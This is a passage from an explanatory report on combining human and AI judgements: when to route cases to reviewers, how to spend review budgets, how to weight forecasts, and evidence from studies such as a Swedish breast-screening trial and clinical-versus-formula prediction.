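The result may not hold where people have information the AI lacks. Participants in this experiment could look up facts on the web, but so could Sol. A recruiter who phones an applicant or a screener who hears a caller describe a child has such information, which can raise *V* across the whole range. In theory, someone who combined it correctly with the AI's probability would never do worse than the AI on average, and the only reason to automate would be the cost of that person's time. Few reviewers combine evidence that well, and an employer can only find out how well its own reviewers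 do by measuring their performance.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training an AI system to select which cases to pass to a person. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a classifier predicts the answer and a second component, the "rejector", determines whether to hand over the whole case.

The developers train the system on past cases for which they have both the correct answer and a person's decision. The training seeks the lowest total of

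errors on cases the AI keeps + errors people make on cases it passes on + cost of the reviews.

Suppose hiring software correctly assesses 85% of applicants with conventional careers and 65% of those with career breaks, but reports the same confidence for both groups. Recruiters correctly assess 75% of each group. A rule based on reported confidence would treat both groups the same. A referral system that had learned from the recruiters' past decisions would send them the applicants with career breaks. If the developers train the hiring software and the referral system together, the software can also specialise in the cases it will keep.

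Some evidence suggests that people and AI have different strengths of this kind. In one of Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, people were better at noticing attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI was better at detecting technical threats. A rule based on the type of threat might therefore work where one based on confidence failed, although the researchers did not test such a rule.

Learning to defer requires data that many organisations lack, such as how rejected applicants would have performed. The trained rule can also become outdated when experienced reviewers leave.

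*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also points out that the standard method treats a person's skill as fixed, although the right help might improve it. Xu and colleagues tested such help on the questions where their model was least confident. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. The improvement came mainly from people accepting correct suggestions, and they did not become significantly better at the questions the model got wrong.

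### Spending a fixed review budget

Most organisations have too few reviewers to do every worthwhile review. A sensible approach is to rank cases by expected saving per minute of review and work down the list until the time runs out. The following example is invented.

| Benefits case | Gain in chance of a correct decision | Cost of an error | Review time | Expected saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
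| Fraud accusation | 5 points | $4,000 | 20 minutes | $10 |
| Disputed income | 12 points | $500 | 10 minutes | $6 |
| Missing document | 20 points | $100 | 5 minutes | $4 |

With 30 minutes, the reviewer should take the fraud accusation and the disputed income. A person would improve the missing-document decision the most, but it comes last because a mistake there matters least.

A different calculation applies when reviewers check samples to learn how an AI performs on several kinds of work. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, build on a rule from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, under which the number of checks for each kind of work should be proportional to

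√(importance × remaining uncertainty ÷ cost per check).

Remaining uncertainty is how much people's answers still vary once the AI's predictions are accounted for. The square root is there because each further check on the same kind of work adds less information. If safety complaints are four times as important as billing complaints and otherwise similar, they should get twice as many checks, so 300 checks would be split into 200 for safety and 100 for billing.

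Organisations rarely know the remaining uncertainty in advance, so Ye and colleagues developed a method that estimates it from the checks already made and adjusts the next ones. In a 68-question survey, the hardest question had ten times the uncertainty of the easiest, but the method needed at most 4.5% fewer human answers than an even split to reach the same accuracy. The advantage was much larger in constructed examples where importance, cost and difficulty all varied, with errors up to 40% lower. An even split is therefore a reasonable start unless some kinds of work matter far more than others.

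### Asking a person about part of a case

A reviewer can judge part of a case instead of all of it. Tan and colleagues studied which parts to ask reviewers about, using 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They divided peer review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence. An AI scored all ten, and a formula predicted each paper's average review score from the AI's scores and a few human ones.

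In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

(effect on the final score)² × variation in human scores that the AI's scores don't explain.

How much a person's opinion adds doesn't depend only on the size of the AI's mistakes. If hiring software scores every applicant's communication one point too high, the employer can subtract a point without asking anyone. If the software gives nearly everyone a 7 for originality while recruiters' scores range from 2 to 9, a recruiter's opinion adds a lot, but it is worth asking for only if originality affects who gets the job.

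Asking about three aspects was almost as good as asking about all ten. The average prediction errors were within 0.013 points of each other on a ten-point scale. The same three aspects worked for every paper.

The researchers in this study used a language model to extract the human scores from existing reviews, so no reviewer answered questions about only three aspects. The overall scores they were trying to predict came from the same reviews. They say this probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice.

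A fixed list may work less well in other settings. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, simulated a person estimating house prices from a few characteristics. Choosing up to ten characteristics separately for each house reduced the loss from wrong estimates by more than half compared with always showing the same ones. The loss was also lower than when all 43 were shown, because some characteristics misled the simulated person. Real people might react differently.

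Letting an AI decide how to divide a case is also risky. Xu and colleagues had their model break difficult questions into smaller ones and pass people the parts it had low confidence in. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve deception detection. For example, when given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model wrote questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the speaker was being deceptive.

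### Routing in breast screening

The best evidence on routing in practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to a system that used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each scan.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used an AI that gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also flagged the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false. Radiologists could see every scan's risk score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or higher.

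Under this rule, 100 women need about 90 + 2 × 10 = 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. The actual reduction was 44%.

Sending the scans with the highest scores to two people is consistent with reviewing uncertain cases. Cancer is so rare in screening that only about one in 20 scans with the top score would show it, judging by the detection rates in the trial. The top scores are therefore where the AI's prediction is least certain and where a missed cancer is most likely.

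Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
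| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the second row as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, and it succeeded. The increase in cancers found at screening is much clearer evidence of a benefit, although some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. None of the published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

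The trial tested routing and AI assistance together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Its radiologists were also mostly experienced and worked at a single centre. Still, it is a rare case of a routing rule reducing human work in a real service without an apparent loss of quality. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

#### Removing the person from low-risk cases

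At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a study of 31,301 women that instead let the AI clear low-risk scans by itself, while two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to cancer.fr, this reduced the workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, and the study could not show that the AI strategy's recall rate was acceptably close to that of standard screening.

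Clinics can also send cases for extra review when the AI disagrees with the radiologist. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports on the British GEMINI study, in which radiologists first decided without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decided not to recall a woman and the AI disagreed, two or three senior radiologists reviewed the case. This catches human errors and uses the AI's strengths, but it adds work. Because the extra review covers only decisions not to recall, it can add recalls but not remove them.

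### Reasons to review that accuracy leaves out

A good review is worth more when the stakes are high. If a person raises accuracy by two percentage points and an error costs $50,000, each review is worth $1,000 on average. But when the person is less accurate than the AI, higher stakes increase the harm from letting that person decide. In that case, the organisation should give the reviewer better information or find a more qualified one.

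Irreversible decisions deserve more human review because nobody can correct an error later. A company can refund a wrongly charged customer, but a court can't give back the weeks a defendant wrongly spent in jail. Some errors are reversible only in theory. Rejected applicants can ask for another look, but most of the harm will remain if few of them know this or have time to ask.

*V* has no meaning for contested questions of judgement until someone decides what counts as right. For example, an employer and its recruiters might disagree about whether years spent caring for a parent should count as relevant experience. Once the employer has settled on a rule for all applicants, people should handle the applications it doesn't cover.

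An organisation may also want a person to make every decision for the sake of dignity or accountability. In the fact-checking experiment, this was 2.6 points less accurate than the best routing rule. That loss may be acceptable when the decision is about someone's liberty, but probably not when it is about sorting email.

### Checking a random sample

Any rule that selects cases by the AI's confidence will miss the errors it makes confidently, because those cases never reach a person. Reviewers can find such errors by also checking a random sample of the cases the AI would otherwise decide alone.

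A fairly small random sample can reveal a common problem. If the AI is wrong in 1% of its confident decisions, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An employer that finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen automatic rejections can therefore be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 1%. There could still be nearly 100 mistakes in 10,000 rejections. Random sampling is also poor at finding very rare errors, so the most harmful decisions need their own checks.

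The sample must come from the same population as the cases nobody reviews, a condition that Ye and colleagues also set for their method. Complaints and appeals don't meet it, because people who complain may differ from those who don't.

An organisation can check some groups of decisions more heavily than others if it corrects for the different checking rates afterwards. Suppose reviewers check one in 10 of the borderline automatic decisions and find three errors, then check one in 100 of the high-confidence ones and find two. The estimated totals are 3 × 10 = 30 errors among the borderline decisions and 2 × 100 = 200 among the high-confidence ones. Without the correction, the borderline decisions would appear to contain more errors. The estimates are rough because they rest on so few errors, but they would justify checking a larger sample of high-confidence decisions.

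Reviewers should judge the sampled cases before they see the AI's answer, to avoid anchoring on it. When a reviewer disagrees with the AI, the AI may still be right, especially on cases where it is usually more accurate than people. Where possible, the organisation should check who was right by waiting for the actual outcome or asking a second reviewer.

Random samples also keep the routing rule up to date. If people review only cases with probabilities between 33% and 69%, nobody will notice when they become better than the AI at cases with a probability of 75%. In hiring, an employer could interview a few randomly chosen applicants from the red list and hire those who do well. Their later performance would provide some of the missing evidence about low-scoring applicants.

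## How should human and AI judgements be weighted?

The more accurate judgement should usually count for more, but the right weight also depends on whether the person and the AI make the same mistakes. A person who is less accurate than the AI can still improve the result if their mistakes differ from the AI's, but if the mistakes are mostly the same, the person's judgement may deserve no weight.

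### Three ways to combine two judgements

Suppose hiring software gives an applicant a 40% chance of doing well in the job, and a recruiter who hasn't seen the score would say 70%. The company could reach a final figure in three ways:

- The recruiter looks at the score and blends it with her own opinion in her head. If she settles on 50%, she has given herself a weight of one third, because she ended up a third of the way from the software's figure to her own.
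- A formula blends the two separate judgements. If the company gives the recruiter a weight of 0.2, the result is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40 = 46%.
- One side decides and the other may correct it. The software's 40% stands unless the recruiter overrides it, so her weight is 0 for most applicants and 1 for the rest.

When a reviewer combines her own judgement with the AI's in her head, nobody chooses the weight, and it can change from one applicant to the next without her noticing. The radiologists described earlier gave the AI too little weight and also double-counted evidence that they and the AI shared. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that double counting can make a person's decisions worse even when the AI's output contains useful information. In its model, the person may do better without seeing a weak AI's advice.

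A formula at least makes the weight visible, so the company can compare it with past results. But this is the nominal weight, and the recruiter's effective weight may be quite different.

### The best fixed weight

Suppose the recruiter and the software each predict how a manager will rate a new employee after a year, on a ten-point scale. A formula combines them:

final estimate = *w_h* × person's estimate + (1 − *w_h*) × AI's estimate.

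Let σ_h and σ_a be the standard deviations of the person's and the AI's errors. The correlation between those errors, ρ, is 0 if they are unrelated, close to 1 if the two nearly always miss in the same direction, and negative if they tend to miss in opposite directions. If neither side is biased, so that the errors of each average out to zero, the average squared error of the combined estimate is

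*w_h*²σ_h² + (1 − *w_h*)²σ_a² + 2*w_h*(1 − *w_h*)ρσ_aσ_h.

Plotted against *w_h*, this makes a U-shaped curve. The best weight is at the bottom, where the slope is zero:

2*w_h*σ_h² − 2(1 − *w_h*)σ_a² + 2(1 − 2*w_h*)ρσ_aσ_h = 0.

Solving for *w_h* gives

*w_h* = (σ_a² − ρσ_aσ_h) ÷ (σ_a² + σ_h² − 2ρσ_aσ_h).

Bates and Granger introduced this method for combining pairs of forecasts in 1969, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022). The table applies it to an AI whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and a person whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The average squared error is 1 for the AI alone and 4 for the person alone.

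| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the person | Squared error at the best weight | Squared error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

If the errors are independent, the person should get a weight of 0.2, which reduces the squared error by a fifth compared with using the AI alone. Equal weights would raise it by a quarter, so the company would do better to ignore the person than to weight the two equally. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the person should get no weight. In general, a less accurate person should get a positive weight only if the correlation is below σ_a ÷ σ_h.

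The negative weight in the last row follows from the same logic. If the recruiter and the software tend to err in the same direction and the recruiter errs by more, a recruiter's estimate above the software's suggests that both are too high, so the best estimate is slightly below the software's. An employer would struggle to justify lowering an applicant's score because the recruiter rated her highly, so it would be more sensible to set the weight to zero.

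Combining human and AI judgements helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, if the true value is 50 and the person estimates 60 while the AI estimates 45, a weight of 0.2 on the person's estimate and 0.8 on the AI's gives 48, which is closer than either. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) explains geometrically that a weighted average can remove only the part of the AI's error that lies in the direction of its disagreement with the person. If the person usually disagrees in the wrong direction, no positive weight on their judgement will help.

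#### Correcting each judgement first

According to *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), the formula assumes that both estimates are unbiased, that the weights add up to one and that the aim is to minimise squared error. If errors in one direction do more harm, as with a missed cancer, the best weights can change. Bates and Granger first checked each set of forecasts for bias and corrected it, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026).

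That step can matter more than the weighting. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared GPT-5's forecasts with people's on two sets of questions, one about real-world events and the other about the results of 43 social science experiments.

| | Real-world events | Social science experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between human and AI errors | 0.963 | 0.216 |
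| Squared error, people's forecasts as given | 0.514 | 0.0104 |
| Squared error, people's forecasts after statistical correction | 0.154 | 0.00524 |
| Squared error, corrected forecasts combined with GPT-5's | 0.154 | 0.00510 |

Correcting the human forecasts cut their squared error by half or more. Adding GPT-5's forecasts then made no visible difference on the first set and reduced the error by less than 3% on the second.

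Byun and Wilder also tried prompts designed to make the AI's errors less like people's. On the social science questions, a prompt asking for contrarian reasoning lowered the correlation between the AI's errors and people's to −0.338. GPT-5's own forecasts became less accurate, but the combined error fell further, to 0.00490. An organisation that chooses an AI only by its accuracy could therefore miss one that would add more to its staff's judgement. However, this was the only prompt that made the correlation negative, and it did so on only one of the two question sets.

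The correlation between human and AI errors matters even more when nobody knows how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder prove that if the errors are negatively correlated, a person can safely give the AI a little weight knowing only that it has some minimum of useful information. If the errors are positively correlated, the person needs stronger evidence that the AI is good or that their own judgement is poor.

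#### When equal weights are good enough

An organisation has to estimate the correlation from past cases, and a small sample gives a poor estimate. Suppose the true correlation in the first example is 0.5. With 30 past cases, the estimate could easily be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.73, and the person's weight would then range from 0.15 to −0.22.

Economists have long faced the problem of how to weight forecasts when combining them. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes the "forecast combination puzzle", the finding that weights estimated from data often do worse than equal weights. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives conditions under which equal weights are best: the forecasts are unbiased and equally accurate, and the errors of every pair have the same correlation. With one person and one AI there is only one pair, so unbiased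 forecasts need only be equally accurate.

Equal weights are therefore a sensible start if the person and the AI are about equally good. If their errors are independent, an equally weighted average beats the AI alone only while the person's errors are less than about 1.7 times as large as the AI's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.3 times.

### Giving the person more weight on some cases

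A fixed weight treats every case alike, but a person may be much better than the AI at some kinds of case and much worse at others. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, modelled a weight that varies. For each kind of case,

combined loss = (1 − weight on the person) × AI's loss + weight on the person × person's loss,

where loss is any measure of error.

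In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.50. Patients come in two equally common types, labelled A and B here.

| Scenario | Patients | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Weight on doctor | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the wrong place | Type A | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| | Type B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
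| | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Weight in the right place | Type A | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| | Type B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Right place, larger differences | Type A | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| | Type B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctor has an average weight of one half in all three scenarios. In the first, the doctor has most influence over the patients they judge least accurately, and the loss of 0.79 is worse than the doctor or the algorithm could achieve alone. Moving the weight to the other patients reduces the loss to 0.53. This is still slightly worse than the algorithm alone, because the doctor's advantage on type B is small. Only the third scenario achieves complementarity.

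The condition that Donahue and colleagues prove is easier to use in this form:

gain over the AI alone = average of [weight on the person × (AI's loss − person's loss)].

In the third scenario, this is [0.25 × (0.20 − 1.15) + 0.75 × (0.80 − 0.35)] ÷ 2 = 0.05, the difference between 0.50 and 0.45. The person must therefore be better than the AI on some kind of case and have enough weight there. Combining them can help even when both find the same cases difficult. In another of the paper's examples, the doctor and the algorithm both do worse on the same type of patient, but the combined loss is still 0.45 because the doctor is far better than the algorithm on the other type.

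In this model, a constant weight can never achieve complementarity. With a weight of one half on every patient, the average loss would be 0.625 in all three scenarios, midway between 0.75 and 0.50. A constant weight of 0.2 beat the AI alone in the earlier example because errors could cancel. Donahue and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the combined loss on each kind of case always lies between the person's and the AI's. A real organisation could benefit both from relying on the right judge for each case, as in their model, and from cancelling errors, as in Bates and Granger's formula.

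Amin and colleagues point out that this model takes the weights as given. It doesn't explain how a doctor would know which patients are type A.

#### Who loses when the average improves

In the third scenario, the average loss falls from 0.75 with the doctor alone to 0.45 when the doctor sees the algorithm's output. Type A patients gain a great deal, but the loss for type B patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46.

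Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, complementarity always leaves at least one kind of case without a benefit. The pair can beat the algorithm only by using the person's judgement where the person is better. On those cases, any weight on the algorithm moves the result away from the better judgement. The clinic can avoid harming these patients only by leaving them entirely to the doctor, and then their results stay the same. If the clinic could tell the two types apart, it could let the doctor grade type B and the algorithm type A, for an average loss of 0.275.

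This is a fairness problem if the types correspond to groups such as men and women. But the same arrangement can make results more equal. The doctor's loss differs by 0.80 between the two types, while the combined loss differs by only 0.02.

Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, consider individual patients instead of groups. In their illustration, using an AI reduces missed cancers from 55 to 40 per 1,000 patients. The AI leads the clinician to find 25 cancers they would otherwise have missed, and to miss 10 they would otherwise have found. They assume that the clinic would discover 80% of those 10 misses, because a missed cancer usually leads to an investigation, but only 1% of the 25 successes. The clinic could therefore abandon a system that was helping its patients overall.

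### Why no rule works everywhere

Suppose a company knows that its recruiter and its software are both calibrated, but has never studied how their predictions are related. It might average the two probabilities or follow whichever side is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that both rules will sometimes be less accurate than the worse of the recruiter and the software. The same is true of any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes-or-no decision, unless it in effect always follows the same side.

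An invented example shows why. Two companies each have 100 applicants, and their recruiters and software give exactly the same probabilities.

| Recruiter | Software | Applicants | Would do well at company A | Would do well at company B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

The best rule at one company is the worst at the other, even though both recruiters and the software are calibrated. Each rates 50 applicants at 80%, of whom 40 would do well, and 50 at 40%, of whom 20 would.

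| Rule | Accuracy at company A | Accuracy at company B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the recruiter | 70% | 70% |
| Follow the software | 70% | 70% |
| Average the two and invite anyone above 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Invite only if both are above 50% | 80% | 60% |

Under all four rules, a company invites the applicants whom both the recruiter and the software rate at 80% and rejects those whom both rate at 40%. The rules differ only in how they treat the 20 applicants on whom the two disagree. All 20 would do badly at company A and well at company B. Calibration can't show this difference, because it is measured separately for the recruiter and the software. A company could work out which rule to use from its past disagreements if it knew how those applicants had turned out.

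The theorem has one exception. If a calibrated judge gives a probability of 0% or 100%, it is safe to follow them whatever the other side thinks. A probability of 95% isn't enough, because it may be badly wrong in the cases where the other side disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one side make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious mistakes, and compare this with automated line calls in tennis. The exception supports overrides based on facts as decisive as Meehl's broken leg, but not on strong impressions.

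The theorem also concerns only the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions. When the aim is a probability with a low squared error, averaging the human and AI estimates never does worse than the less accurate of the two, but it can do worse than the more accurate one, as equal weights did in the first example.

### Learning the weights from past cases

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, gained accuracy by combining people's judgements with an AI's. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and ovens, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition systems classified the same photographs. Neither group had access to the other's answers. The researchers then used photographs with known answers to train a statistical model on how accurate the people and the AI each were, how the confidence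 of each related to its accuracy, and how strongly their scores were correlated. They tested the model on other photographs.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model had the information the theorem assumes is missing. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee a gain, but records of both judgements and the correct answers can make a gain possible.

The gain came from differences between people and machines. A person's scores correlated with a machine's at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines. A person paired with a machine could therefore beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines, even when one of the two was less accurate. But this happened only when the person and the machine were about equally accurate.

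Confidence ratings also helped. On the most distorted photographs, combining only the categories chosen by the human and the AI gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding their confidence and a correction for typical mistakes, such as confusing two particular categories, raised it to 74.8%. Asking reviewers how sure they are takes almost no effort, so an organisation that plans to combine judgements should record their answers.

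Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, found a simpler method that worked at least as well. For a choice between two options, it adds up

weight on the person × person's confidence + weight on the AI × AI's confidence,

counting confidence as positive for the first option and negative for the second. The weights come from past cases. Suppose the AI has a weight of 2 and the person a weight of 1. If the person favours the first option with a confidence of 3 and the AI favours the second with a confidence of 1, the total is 3 − 2 = +1, so the first option wins. Without the confidence ratings, the total would be 1 − 2 = −1 and the AI would prevail.

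Yáñez and colleagues asked neuroscience experts and language models to tell the real summary of a study from one with altered results, then combined their judgements, taking confidence into account. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding a person improved every team of models. A person and a model also did better than two models. When the researchers ignored confidence, adding a person no longer reliably helped.

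The researchers used older Llama 2 models that were only a little better than the experts, because a person can add little to a far superior AI. Today's models are much stronger, so these results are better evidence that the method works than of how much it would help now. In the study by Shi and colleagues described earlier, automatic rules for choosing between human and AI answers did slightly worse than the better of the two. An organisation needs past data to find a good rule, but the data may show that the best rule is to follow the AI.

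### Using people's observations in a formula

Psychologists were comparing formulas with expert judgement long before modern AI. When Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in 1954, the formula did at least as well as the experts in practically all of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the experts were clearly better in 8. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues) put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

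*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) is the best summary for hiring and university admissions. It compares experts' predictions with those from formulas that used the same information or less. The table shows how strongly each kind of prediction correlated with later outcomes.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
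|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

These averages come from only 25 groups of people, and the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the outcomes under the strictest correction for overfitting. But its advantage for job performance is large, even though the experts knew the jobs and often had extra information about the applicants.

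Experts do worse mainly because they are inconsistent. A recruiter may weigh one applicant's interview heavily and the next applicant's hardly at all. Kuncel and colleagues cite research in which a formula built from an expert's own past judgements predicted better than the expert. The less accurate bail judges were also inconsistent.

People's observations are still useful. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information and less good at combining it. In an early study by Wittman, which Grove and Meehl describe, psychiatrists rated schizophrenic patients on 30 features, some of which were highly subjective and relied on clinical impressions. A scale added up the ratings to predict how each patient would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale was right for about 81% of the patients, while the psychiatric staff's own overall predictions were right for about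 45%.

*In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction* (Dana and Thomas, 2006) also argues, based on its own two studies, that clinicians supply information that statistics can't replace, but that a formula should combine it. In the second study, people's overall predictions were less accurate than a mechanical combination of their smaller judgements.

These studies compared experts with simple formulas, but didn't test how to combine a person's ratings with a modern AI's score. It is reasonable to expect the same weakness when reviewers use such a score, because it is one more piece of information they have to weigh consistently. Professionals often say they use both judgement and formulas, but Grove and Meehl reply that someone must still use one or the other to turn the facts about a person into a single prediction.

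Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) note that few organisations use a formula in hiring and education. For organisations that lack data, Kuncel and colleagues suggest setting the weights from published research or the pooled opinion of several experts, because moderate changes in the weights usually have little effect on accuracy. An employer could ask recruiters to rate a few specific qualities, such as how clearly an applicant explained a past project, before they see the software's score. A formula would then combine the ratings with the score, and recruiters would override the result only if the formula left out a decisive fact.

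## How can weighting human input distort outcomes?

A formula can give people's judgement much more or less influence than its designers intended. An input's nominal weight is the share the formula assigns to it, such as half for the software's score and half for the recruiter's. Its effective weight is the share of the differences between final results that it accounts for. The two can differ widely even if everyone applies the formula correctly, and nobody would notice by reading the formula.

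### Counting the AI's score twice

Suppose a company averages its software's score with a recruiter's, but the recruiter sees the software's score before she gives her own. She will probably anchor on it. If the software's score is *s* and her own opinion is *h*, she might report 0.6*s* + 0.4*h*. The company then calculates

0.5*s* + 0.5 × (0.6*s* + 0.4*h*) = 0.8*s* + 0.2*h*.

The recruiter's nominal half has become a fifth, because the software's score entered twice.

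In the opening example, the software gives the applicant a score of 40%, and the recruiter's own opinion might be 70%. After seeing the software's score, the recruiter reports 52%, and the final score is 46%. If she had reported her 70% before seeing the software's score, the final score would have been 55%. With a threshold of 50%, whether the applicant gets an interview depends on when the recruiter sees the software's score.

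The company could try to undo this by changing the weights. For the recruiter's own opinion to count for half again, it would have to give her report a weight of 1.25 and the software a weight of −0.25. That works only if every recruiter anchors by the same amount. The pathology experiment suggests they don't, since more experienced people relied less on the AI.

The better remedy is to record the reviewer's judgement before she sees the AI's output, and to use that judgement in the formula. If she changes her mind after seeing it, the company can store the new rating separately.

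### When the person and the AI share evidence

Combining separate judgements can still count the same evidence twice. If the recruiter and the software both assess the same written answers, they may agree because the same sentence raised both their ratings. Treating their agreement as independent confirmation is correlation neglect, the same mistake the radiologists made.

Amin and colleagues use a medical example to show how much independent evidence matters. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both flag it and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83%. But if the AI relies on the same blood test as the doctor and always reaches the same conclusion, its flag adds no information and the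 chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who neglects this correlation would believe it is 83%.

#### How overlap decides who should judge

To work out when advice helps, Amin and colleagues model a person who estimates an unknown quantity from many small clues. The person has some of the clues and the AI has some, and they may share others. The model has four quantities:

- λ, the overlap, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.
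- τ_H is the precision of the person's evidence. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the errors, so it rises with the number of clues.
- τ_A is the precision of the AI's evidence.
- τ_0 is the precision of the guess anyone could make without either.

A person who neglects the overlap combines all three sources in proportion to their precision, as if they were independent. The average squared error is then

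1 ÷ *T* + 2λτ_A ÷ *T*², where *T* = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A.

The first part is the error the person would make if nothing overlapped, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The error is 1 ÷ (τ_0 + τ_H) for the person alone and 1 ÷ (τ_0 + τ_A) for the AI alone. The smallest of the three errors shows who should decide. The table applies this rule with τ_0 and τ_H both set to 1.

| Overlap | Person should decide alone | Person should decide with the AI | AI should decide alone |
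|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | AI's precision below 2.56 | Above 2.56 |
| 60% | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | Above 1.21 |
| 90% | Below 1.00 | Never | Above 1.00 |

With 60% overlap, an AI with a precision of 0.2 raises the person's error from 0.500 to 0.504. An AI as precise as the person lowers it to 0.467, which is better than either achieves alone. If the AI's precision is 1.5, the person's error with its help falls to 0.433, but the AI's error alone would be lower, at 0.400.

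The first turning point is always at 50% overlap. Below that, even a weak AI helps, because most of what it contributes is new to the person. Above it, a weak AI mostly repeats what the person already knows and makes the estimate worse. The second turning point depends on the person's precision and is 75% in this example. Above that point, giving the person the AI's advice is never the best arrangement.

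All the harm in this model comes from how the person uses the AI's advice, so replacing someone who correctly allowed for the overlap between the AI's information and their own would never be better. Improving the AI doesn't remove the problem, because a newer version that draws more clues from the same sources will repeat about the same share of what people know. In the model, steady improvement therefore leads to automation unless people get better at using the advice. New sources of information, such as an extra sensor, could change the overlap.

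These results are theoretical, and the exact thresholds shouldn't guide a real decision. The model assumes that the person knows exactly how accurate both sources are and misjudges only the overlap. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment also gave the AI too little weight. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real settings to future work.

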